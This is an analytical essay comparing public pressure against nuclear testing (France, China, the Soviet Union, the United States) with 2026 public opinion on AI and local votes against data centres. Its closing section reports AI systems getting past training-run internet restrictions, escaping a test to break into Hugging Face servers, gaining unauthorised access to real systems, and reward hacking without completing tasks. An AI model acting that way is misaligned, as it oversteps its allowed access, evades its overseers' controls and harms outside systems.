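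Protest against the tests depended on more than distance. Sydney, Santiago, Los Angeles and Vancouver are all roughly 6,000 to 7,000 kilometres from Mururoa, yet the tests became a national issue in Australia, provoked considerable protest in Chile and aroused little interest in the United States or Canada. Australians thought of the South Pacific islands as their neighbourhood and had quarrelled with France for years over its rule in New Caledonia, another Pacific territory. Polynesians had a more direct grievance, because a government on the other side of the world was using their islands for tests it would not have allowed at home.

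But France also ruled Polynesia in the 1980s, so colonial rule cannot by itself explain why the reaction was larger in 1995. It probably made people more willing to believe the worst of France once Chirac had broken the 1992 moratorium. Chirac blamed the Australian media for the scale of the outcry, and some broadcasters did encourage listeners to jam the consulates' telephone lines. But journalists had covered French testing for decades. In 1995 they had a date for the first explosion nearly three months in advance, which gave campaigners time to organise and newspapers an event to build up to.

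## Which governments public pressure reaches

China also tested nuclear weapons underground in 1995. It exploded one in May, a month before Chirac's announcement, and another on 17 August, less than three weeks before the first French explosion. Paul Keating, Australia's prime minister, called the August test a serious threat to world peace, but the Australian public largely ignored it. Nossal and Vivian report no mass protests, union bans or boycott against China, and no loss of business for Chinese restaurants.

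### Five explanations for the difference

Nossal and Vivian consider five explanations for Australians' anger at France, partly by asking whether each would also predict anger at China.

They accept that domestic politics influenced the government's response. Keating's Labor Party was nearing the end of its term and trailed badly in the polls, and opposition politicians goaded it to be tougher. But the coming election did not cause voters' anger, and the parties agreed about the tests themselves. Cabinet papers described in The Strategist's *The National Archives releases (part 3)* (2018) also suggest that the pressure came from the public. The papers show ministers trying to balance their opposition to the tests against the test ban treaty that France had promised to sign.

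Newspapers and radio stations joined the protests, but Nossal and Vivian think editors mostly followed their audiences. They doubt that editors could have aroused similar anger at China, though this is a guess, since no editor seems to have tried.

Distance is also a poor explanation, although Nossal and Vivian get the geography partly wrong. They write that China's test site at Lop Nor, in Xinjiang, is closer to Australia than Mururoa is. This is true of Perth, which is about 8,600 kilometres from Lop Nor and 10,100 from Mururoa, but Sydney is about 10,500 kilometres from Lop Nor and only 6,900 from Mururoa. Distance might therefore help explain the anger in Sydney, but not the arson attack on the French consul's premises in Perth. Nossal and Vivian put more weight on Australians seeing the South Pacific, but not central Asia, as their neighbourhood.

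Australians who opposed nuclear weapons or feared for the environment should have objected to Chinese tests as well as French ones. Nossal and Vivian conclude that these feelings cannot account for the anger at France. They are right that the feelings cannot explain why Australians singled out France. But the protests may still have depended on them, because Australians who did not mind nuclear tests would have had little reason to protest against French ones.

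Nossal and Vivian prefer the explanation that Australians were angry at France itself. The two countries had a long history of quarrels. After New Zealand jailed two French agents for sinking the *Rainbow Warrior*, France threatened New Zealand's exports to Europe until it agreed to let them serve their sentences in French custody. France then released both early and decorated one. In 1986 Chirac, then prime minister, publicly called his Australian counterpart "very stupid" for his comments on New Caledonia. Nossal and Vivian also suggest that Australians expected arrogance from a great power such as China, but resented it in a country that was only pretending to be one. Australians could also be angry at France without giving up much, because trade between the two countries was modest and they could buy French products or their equivalents elsewhere.

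### Other reasons to single out France

France broke its testing moratorium in 1995, which explains the timing of the protests better than the well-documented history of bad relations does, since France had the same reputation in the late 1980s and met much less protest. China had never stopped testing, which helps explain why Australians reacted more strongly to France.

Not every promise had this effect. China joined the other nuclear powers in pledging "utmost restraint" and tested within days, but the Australian public still did not protest. This vague pledge evidently mattered less to Australians than the three years in which France had conducted no tests.

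China's exports were also harder to boycott because few had well-known brands, whereas shoppers could easily recognise champagne or a Renault. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Australians who wanted to punish China could have avoided Chinese restaurants and did not. Restaurants that merely had French names, by contrast, lost customers.

Nossal and Vivian also suggest, but do not explore, that people may have protested against France because they thought a democracy might listen. Campaigners could reach French voters, journalists and wine growers, and sail a ship to Mururoa. China's test site at Lop Nor was far inland in a closed military area, and China gave no date in advance that campaigners could plan around. Nossal and Vivian did not survey the protesters, so they cannot separate this calculation from dislike of France. If it did matter, protest may be concentrated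 on the governments most open to it, while others face little.

### China's tests in the open air

China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. By UNSCEAR's figures, its 22 atmospheric tests released about 20 megatons, twice as much as France's. France still faced the larger protest campaign, so the amount of fallout did not determine the amount of protest.

China seems to have faced nothing like the union bans, protest boats and lawsuits that France met in 1972 and 1973. When Chinese fallout reached Pennsylvania in 1976, few Americans complained. Japan was downwind too, but its movement against the bomb had split in the early 1960s, partly over whether to condemn tests by communist states.

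Foreign campaigners had little influence over China in those years. It exported few consumer goods and had no seat at the United Nations until 1971. Its own citizens could not vote the government out, and the state controlled what they read about fallout. France stopped atmospheric testing in 1974, while China continued until 1980.

China eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. It too had a substitute, having tested underground since 1969. It stopped testing altogether in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that year, without having faced a public campaign on the scale of the one against France. Governments can evidently have enough reasons other than public pressure to stop testing.

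### How protest closed a Soviet test site

The Soviet Union was an authoritarian state when people in Kazakhstan protested against its main nuclear test site, near the city of Semipalatinsk. It had carried out more than 450 tests there over four decades (Kruzman 2024, *Long live the test ban*). Local doctors had tried to warn the authorities about illness, but the military blamed poverty and poor nutrition. Underground testing after 1963 spared people the worst of the fallout, although the explosions often leaked. According to Arms Control Wonk, the Soviet Union was by far the worst offender for such leaks.

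In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from two tests. A pilot at a nearby air base telephoned Olzhas Suleimenov, a well-known poet running for the Soviet parliament, and told him that a cloud more than a mile wide had drifted over populated areas. On 26 February Suleimenov interrupted a televised reading of his poems to speak against the tests and call a public meeting. About 5,000 people came two days later, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*, and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named after the American and Soviet test sites. An open letter by four Kazakh writers, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Group Seeks Total A-Test Ban*, accused the state of waging a "silent atomic war" on its own people.

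More than a million people signed the movement's petition. The authorities carried out no tests at the site for five months, then invited journalists and the movement's representatives to watch the next one. The movement's own record, Wilson Center Digital Archive's *'Nevada-Semipalatinsk' Antinuclear Movement (Kazakhstan, USSR), Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990), shows what followed:

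| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July 1989 | Testing resumes |
| 5–7 August | Protests at Semipalatinsk and the nearby village of Karaul |
| 2 September and 4 October | Two more tests |
| October | Miners in Karaganda threaten to strike unless testing stops |
| 19 October | Another test |
| 21–22 October | Large demonstrations in several cities |
| 23 October | Foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze supports the movement's demands in parliament |
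| 14 November | Kazakhstan's parliament asks the Soviet parliament to decide on closing the site |

The Soviet Union never tested at Semipalatinsk again. Petitions and rallies had not stopped the tests over the summer. The strike threat was more dangerous to the government because Karaganda was a major coal region, but the table cannot show which kind of pressure mattered most. The chronology also comes from campaigners, who had reason to emphasise their own role.

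The protest did not end Soviet testing immediately. Moscow had lost the use of Semipalatinsk but still had a site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where it exploded eight charges together on 24 October 1990, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. In early 1991 it was willing to reduce testing but not to give it up, Kruzman reports. After hardliners in Moscow failed to overthrow Gorbachev that August, Kazakhstan's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, formally closed Semipalatinsk by decree on the 29th.

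Nazarbayev later received much of the credit, but Kamila Smagulova, who studies the movement, says in Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon* that people seriously underestimate the activists. The dates support her, since the explosions had stopped nearly two years before the decree, and in November 1989 the Soviet parliament had passed a resolution to close the site. Togzhan Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's nuclear weapons, told Kruzman that Gorbachev had already planned to limit testing before the movement began, but that even a few more years of tests would have done harm.

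### How much the political opening explains

Nuclear tests in Kazakhstan had leaked radioactive material before, and debris from the Soviet explosion of January 1965 had reached Japan. By 1989, Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, had made it much easier to speak about such leaks. Suleimenov could denounce the military on television and remain in politics, whereas three years earlier the authorities had put down demonstrations in Kazakhstan with deadly force.

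The movement also had help from inside the state. In e-history.kz's *Active members of the movement*, one activist recalls that residents of Semipalatinsk set up their local branch at the Communist Party bureau of the city's medical university. Nazarbayev supported the protests while seeking more autonomy for Kazakhstan and more power for himself. Gorbachev had stopped all Soviet tests from 1985 to 1987, so the protesters were pressing a leader already somewhat sympathetic to their aim.

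The political opening allowed a movement to form, and Moscow's growing weakness allowed Kazakhstan's leaders to act on the movement's demands. The leak and the long history of illness drew so many people to this cause. Protesters could not count on the same result against a government that controls television and can break a strike. Kazakhstan is therefore weak evidence that public pressure could restrain testing by China or Russia today.

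### The order to resume American tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests American warheads. Trump could have meant nuclear explosions or flights of unarmed missiles, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not make clear which.

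More than a year later, the United States had still not announced a nuclear explosion. According to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told senators that officials had not discussed atmospheric tests or decided what form testing would take, but he did not rule out underground explosions. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

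That experiment was a response to allegations about China. In February 2026 DiNanno claimed that China had tested on 22 June 2020 and concealed it by decoupling, exploding a device in a cavity that muffles the shock. The CTBTO said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether there had been one, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which summarised a *New York Times* report. Russia and China deny testing. If governments can hide small explosions even from seismologists, the public has little chance of punishing governments for them.

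The three governments have not resolved the dispute. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports no concrete arms control agreement. Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, has said Moscow would answer an American test with "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

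American law is unlikely to stop Trump from resuming nuclear tests. The 1992 ban was to last only until another country tested, and India did so in 1998. Since then, American restraint has depended largely on successive presidents' decisions, including whether to respect the unratified Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. That leaves more room for informal enforcement, such as public pressure.

### What Americans and Nevadans said

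On the day of the order, YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the U.S. military resuming its testing* (2025) found that 46 per cent of Americans opposed resuming nuclear tests and 34 per cent supported it. The question did not mention explosions, so respondents may have had different kinds of test in mind. TASS's *Americans mostly disapprove of Trump's nuclear testing plan* reported that Republicans supported resuming tests by 60 per cent to 22, while 65 per cent of Democrats were opposed. Most Republicans therefore gave Trump no reason to hold back.

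Opinion looked more hostile in Nevada, which would host any underground tests at a site about 105 kilometres from Las Vegas. *Nevada Legislature Passes Unanimous Resolution Supporting the U.S. Moratorium*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers and organised the campaign, reports a poll commissioned by campaigners in which 73 per cent of Nevada voters opposed explosive testing. The state legislature unanimously supported the moratorium. A 2024 University of Maryland poll, cited in the model resolution *Take Action to Prevent Nuclear Weapons Testing*, found that more than two-thirds of both Republicans and Democrats in Nevada wanted to keep it.

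These results all predate Trump's order, and some Nevada Republicans may have changed their minds once he endorsed testing. Still, NTI's *Nevadans Against Nuclear Weapons Testing* notes that the state's voters play a key role in presidential and Senate elections. Opponents there could hurt a party more than the same number would in a state it was certain to win or lose. TASS's *US lawmakers from Nevada to stand up against nuclear testing* reports that two Nevada Democrats, Senator Jacky Rosen and Representative Steven Horsford, promised within a day of the order to resist it.

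Fear of a rival could weaken this opposition, as it did when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In March 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked Americans in two ways whether they supported a larger nuclear arsenal. *Expanding the U.S. nuclear arsenal faces more opposition than support* (2026) reports that about 28 per cent did. *More Americans support expanding the nuclear arsenal than oppose it* (2026) reports 40 per cent support when the question first described China's nuclear build-up. The poll was about arsenals rather than tests, but it suggests that claims of secret Chinese testing could make an American test more acceptable to the public.

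It is unclear whether a wider protest movement has formed. The visible opposition includes the Nevada coalition and online petitions such as *Say No to Nuclear Testing on Our Soil* (2025), which are more a sign of opinion than a threat of any penalty. Unlike Chirac, Trump did not say how many tests there would be, or where or when, so opponents have had no first explosion to organise against.

The lack of a test is also poor evidence that public opinion has restrained him. The United States has more test data than any other country, and experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that a return to full testing would let its rivals catch up. But Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued in November 2026 that the United States needed explosive tests to learn whether modern electronics would survive a nuclear attack. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US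 Needs to Start Testing* (2026) presented his case favourably but conceded that testing "remains unpopular".

### What makes a government vulnerable

The four governments differed in how the public could reach them:

| | France, 1995 | China, 1995 | Soviet Union, 1989 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Free, but no presidential vote due until 2002 | No competitive national elections | Partly competitive | Free, with Nevada closely contested |
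| Press | Free | State-controlled | Opening up | Free |
| Consumer exports | Well-known brands | Few known brands | Very few | Well-known brands |
| Allies | Most European partners voted for a halt | Few close allies | Allied governments losing power | Many, with their reaction untested |
| Earlier restraint | Moratorium from 1992 | "Utmost restraint" pledge only | Halt from 1985 to 1987 | Moratorium from 1992 |

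A free or partly free press seems to matter most, because people cannot punish a government for a test they have not heard about. Elections did little to restrain Chirac, who had just been elected. In Kazakhstan, a single contested election gave Suleimenov a public platform, even though voters could not remove the Soviet government.

Foreigners can exert pressure through a country's exports and allies, but neither is reliable. Boycotts hurt French wine growers who had not chosen to test, and allies may stay quiet if they depend on the testing country for protection. This could limit foreign pressure on the United States, whose allies rely on it for defence, even though its consumer brands are easy to boycott. An earlier moratorium does not guarantee restraint either, since France's did not stop Chirac from resuming tests.

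Fear of a country's weapons does not reliably predict whether people will punish it. In late 2025, 78 per cent of Americans said China's nuclear weapons concerned them, compared with 30 per cent for France's, according to YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely* (2025). Yet France had faced the largest consumer boycott over testing. Public pressure is therefore likely to restrain open countries more than closed ones, much as the American diplomat Douglas Dillon feared in 1960, and a government that feels more constrained than others can use this as an argument for testing.

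## What the public thinks of AI and has done about it

In 2026 most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and would destroy jobs, but when pollsters asked them to pick one issue, only 2% or 3% picked AI. That November, voters in dozens of American towns restricted data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. They complained mainly about electricity bills, water and noise.

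### Distrust of AI

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 39 per cent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025. Only 9 per cent think it does more good, and 52 per cent think it does equal amounts of harm and good. The increase mostly reverses an earlier improvement, since 40 per cent chose "more harm" in 2023. Among adults under 30, however, the share choosing "more harm" has risen from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent.

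Many people also dislike the speed of AI development. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), slides from a polling firm that works with Democrats, includes a January survey of 8,559 people. Fifty-seven per cent thought AI was moving too fast, 26 per cent thought the pace was right and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. Draeger's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Fox News poll from the same month in which 59 per cent answered "too quickly". Sixty-nine per cent of those Blue Rose Research surveyed expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful.

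None of these questions mentioned a limit on training runs. People who think AI is moving too fast may want one, or they may instead want help for workers or higher taxes on technology companies. Support for a limit could also depend on whether China accepted one, just as Americans in the 1950s mostly opposed stopping nuclear tests unilaterally but welcomed a mutual ban.

In March, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people to choose between two priorities for the government. Fifty-eight per cent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. Twenty per cent preferred incentives to keep the United States ahead of the rest of the world. But the second option also mentioned companies profiting while they eliminated American jobs, so the result does not show that voters would accept falling behind a rival.

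Answers to questions about AI can change a great deal with the wording. In the same slides, 18 per cent of people were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic about AI's "long-term impact" on society, but 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic about the "future development" of AI.

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In February 63 per cent told YouGov (2026) so, and 79 per cent told Gallup they expected it over the next ten years. It is harder to tell how much this worries them. In March, 56 per cent told Blue Rose Research they were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52 per cent were concerned about losing a job within a year for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first. Mentioning AI evidently made people more likely to report a worry, so high concern in such polls is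 weak evidence of what people think about unprompted.

In May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 U.S. adults whether government policy would make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. Two-thirds said it certainly or probably would not, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

### How few people put AI first

Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. The slide with the ranking is undated, though the surveys in the set run from December 2025 to March 2026. AI had already passed guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

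In April the Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults how serious 13 national problems were (Gracia and Shepard 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). AI was not on the list, so the poll cannot show how the public ranks it against other problems. Unemployment was on the list, and only 36 per cent called it a very big problem. Relatively few people therefore saw a serious shortage of jobs already, although most expected AI to cost jobs eventually.

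Other surveys asked people which issues mattered most. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) gives the views of senior congressional staff. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports answers to an open-ended Pew question. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC News poll, and *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives the results of NBC's exit poll from November's congressional elections.

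| Date in 2026 | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Senior congressional staff | Which three issues will matter most to voters? | 6% included AI or data centres |
| July | 1,793 adults | What one issue would you most like candidates to talk about? | 2% technology or AI |
| October | Voters | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
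| November | Voters in the election | How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

The November figures are much higher mainly because the question named data centres and let voters call any number of issues crucial. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026), so 56 per cent for data centres is modest by comparison. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report, likewise concludes from a separate question that the issue did not especially motivate voters.

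Reason argues that the 3 per cent in October understates the issue's importance. Nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and many who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of electricity bills that data centres had pushed up. That is plausible, but it would make the figures better evidence of anger about prices than of concern about AI.

Pew finished interviewing on 12 July, shortly before the public learned of that summer's AI security incidents. NBC asked its question three months later. The percentages are too small and the questions too different to tell whether the incidents made more people rank AI first.

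In 1959, by comparison, 64 per cent of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem, though they were possibly asked a broader question about their fears for the country's future. Someone worried about where AI will lead might name AI when asked about those fears, but not when asked what congressional candidates should discuss. Nuclear testing is a better comparison, because about as few people put it first before the 1963 treaty as now put AI first.

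People who did care about AI had no obvious party to vote for. In July, 51 per cent of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI, compared with 33 per cent on the budget deficit (Daniller et al.).

### Protests against the companies

Some people have protested against AI development itself. In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful models. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. More than 100,000 people signed it, far fewer than the 30 million who signed Japan's petition against hydrogen bombs, even though collecting signatures online takes less effort than going door to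 door.

A boycott of AI would also have limited reach. In February, 58 per cent of Americans told YouGov they had little or no trust in AI, but only 23 per cent used it regularly, so many of those who distrusted it had little use of it to give up. AI companies also sell to other businesses, and in the dispute over Mururoa, industrial buyers were less hostile to French suppliers than shoppers were.

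Employees of AI companies have put pressure on their employers, notably in the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". Their position is closer to that of the scientists who signed Linus Pauling's appeal in 1957 than to that of the public. They know more about the work than outsiders do and may risk their careers by objecting. They can also learn of a training run before it starts, while voters usually hear about a model only after it is finished.

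### Why people oppose data centres

Opposition to data centres grew quickly during 2026. In a Politico poll that Draeger reported in February, 37 per cent of people supported a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent opposed one. Support fell to 23 per cent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it would add $50. By May, seven in ten told Gallup that they opposed a local data centre, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), and 76 per cent opposed one in the November exit poll.

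Some of this increase may come from the wording, since about a third of Politico's respondents took neither side. But dislike of data centres was already strong in some places. Truthout also cites a December 2025 poll in which Americans said they would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near a data centre.

In August survey researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words, and published the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their communities. These were the reasons they gave:

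| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Noise and other harm to their quality of life | 15% |
| General distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Electricity ranked higher when pollsters gave people a list of answers to choose from. In the Politico poll, 29 per cent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 per cent chose blackouts and 21 per cent chose job losses. People in Ohio also complained that officials had kept projects secret, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

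Opponents of data centres may still be expressing a wider fear of AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear that AI will replace them. Exit polls partly support him. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Dislike of AI may make people less willing to tolerate the noise and the bills. But since only 13 per cent mentioned AI when explaining their views, many would probably accept a quiet data centre that paid for its own electricity, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world.

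### The local votes

More than 500 local jurisdictions had passed moratoriums or bans on data centres before the November election, according to Truthout. Ohio alone had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*).

Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November, 21 of them in Ohio. The polling firm Redbud Consulting, cited by KSL, counted 47 measures in 12 states. Restrictions passed in 44 of the 45 places that had finished counting votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

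Few of the Ohio results were close. Eleven of the ballot measures proposed bans, which passed with an average of about 73 per cent of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In Trenton, near the sites of two proposed projects, 80 per cent voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Other towns approved new regulations or voted on whether to recall officials who had supported data centres.

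Many of these votes had legal force, unlike the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982, which were advisory. One measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The ban will therefore stay in place even if residents lose interest.

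Power limits are the closest thing in these votes to a compute cap, because a building's electricity supply limits how much computation it can do. In an October poll by Ohio Northern University, 57 per cent of adults in the state supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps on the largest data centres, Fox 2 Detroit reports. But a town's limit applies to a building, not a training run, so a company can put a larger data centre in another town or spread the work across several sites.

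A ballot measure also lets people oppose a data centre without abandoning their party. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll opposed having one in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates. The local measure was the only penalty these voters imposed. People who disliked nuclear tests in the 1950s could rarely vote on them separately from a candidate's other positions.

### Politicians under pressure

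Texas shows how quickly a politician could change position. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In the summer of 2026, as opposition grew, he ordered a pause on approvals for data centres. According to Nazzaro and Frazin, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic system that issued them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium of her own and defeated him in November.

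In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five percentage points. In Wisconsin David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor, at first opposed a moratorium but supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue, and he also won. Campaigns across the country spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, KSL reports. AI companies put millions of dollars into Ohio races, supporting candidates from both parties, according to The New Republic.

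It is less clear whether anyone lost an election because of data centres. According to a *Newsweek* analysis cited in Edwards (2026), *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, the legislators who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But some of them would have lost anyway, because Republicans did badly almost everywhere under a president whose approval stood at 38 per cent in early exit polls. He was also the industry's most prominent supporter.

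Researchers tried to separate the two in the August survey in Talking Points Memo. Opponents of data centres favoured Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 48 per cent to 25, and the association remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first, because people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted their candidate's view of data centres.

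There is also evidence against a large effect. Just before the election, strategists in both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centres were working poorly. Democrats who featured the issue in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Democrats may also have used the issue most in districts that were already hard for them to win.

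The candidates evidently thought the issue could lose them votes, whether or not it did. Abbott and Crowley changed position before anyone had voted. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, looked at the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called. It found that 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, KSL reported. Politicians who expect an issue to hurt them can change position before it does, which would also explain why the election results show so little effect.

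### What the votes have cost the industry

The Ohio measures will mostly affect future projects, since those that already have permits or are under construction will largely proceed, according to WVXU. The state has more than 200 data centres planned or being built, so the votes came too late to stop many of them. Campaigners are now collecting signatures for an amendment to the Ohio constitution that would ban large data centres, which would prevent companies from moving to a more welcoming town in the state.

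Companies are taking the votes seriously. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, told WOWO that its members had many questions about Ohio's attractiveness. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules. Neither offered to train smaller models. Their concessions addressed residents' complaints, much as weapon designers in the 1950s promised bombs with less fallout.

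The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects new state rules to divide the country into areas that accept data centres and areas that do not. If so, voters will have had more effect on where companies build than on how much. Companies could also build abroad, although President Trump threatened after the election to penalise those that did.

Data centre construction may also slow for financial reasons. On the Thursday after the election, the Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, closed 11 per cent below its peak. KSL attributes this to worries that higher borrowing costs would hold back data centres. If they did, it would be hard to tell how much of any slowdown was due to voters.

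## Whether an AI training run could arouse the public as nuclear tests did

The voters who restricted data centres in 2026 could see the buildings and their own electricity bills. A training run gives them much less to react to, because a data centre looks and sounds much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one. The run produces a file of numbers that the company may keep private for months.

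An argument that training runs could still arouse people as nuclear tests did rests on six premises:

1. Outsiders can learn that a run is happening.
2. Investigators can trace a harm to a particular run.
3. The harm reaches ordinary people in a form they can measure.
4. The public's demand is simple enough to check.
5. Voters, customers or staff can hurt those who train the models.
6. Support for restraint survives a rival's refusal.

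The argument can hold even if one premise is weak. For example, Australians punished France in 1995 for its nuclear tests, although hardly any fallout reached them. But if nobody outside a company knows about a training run, the other five premises hardly matter.

### What outsiders knew about the 2026 runs

In September 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, got past the internet restrictions on an OpenAI training run. The public learned of the incident because OpenAI disclosed it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* dates it to 20 September and reports that the run failed to stop automatically. Staff shut the run down about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, and the news broke around 25 September.

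OpenAI's training pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought training was still on hold, whereas no government could have resumed large atmospheric tests so quietly.

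Anthropic's training was no easier for outsiders to follow. In February it discarded three days of work on a model called Mythos Preview, which had learned to win rewards without completing its tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both episodes at the end of August. The same post disclosed that Anthropic had paused some riskier training for several weeks that summer. According to Nolan (2026), this made Anthropic the second of the leading AI companies to reveal such a pause.

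*Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the first premise on the grounds that hardly anyone could hide a nuclear explosion today, while a large training run may look like ordinary data-centre activity. The contrast is weaker for small underground explosions, since governments still disagree about whether China tested in June 2020, but it holds for the atmospheric tests that aroused the public most.

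Hiding a very large run from everyone would still be difficult, because it needs thousands of specialised chips and the engineers who set it up know what it is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would locate the chips and inspectors would monitor their use. The inspectors would report to governments, however, so voters would learn only what governments chose to release.

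Some outsiders already work inside the companies. Anthropic has agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its offices and tools, but not to its model designs, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. These evaluators may learn about a training run, but they can't freely tell the public.

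### Tracing a harm to a run

The September incident was easy to trace because it happened during training and OpenAI had the records. But there was little harm to trace, since the agent had used its access to ask a public chatbot questions. OpenAI announced that it would not resume training that model.

The more serious incidents of that summer happened while companies or outside evaluators were testing models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) recalls that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because someone had left an internet connection open in another organisation's test. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blamed both poor security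 and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. People could reasonably be angry about the training, the test or the missing safeguards, but only anger about the training would lead them to oppose a training run.

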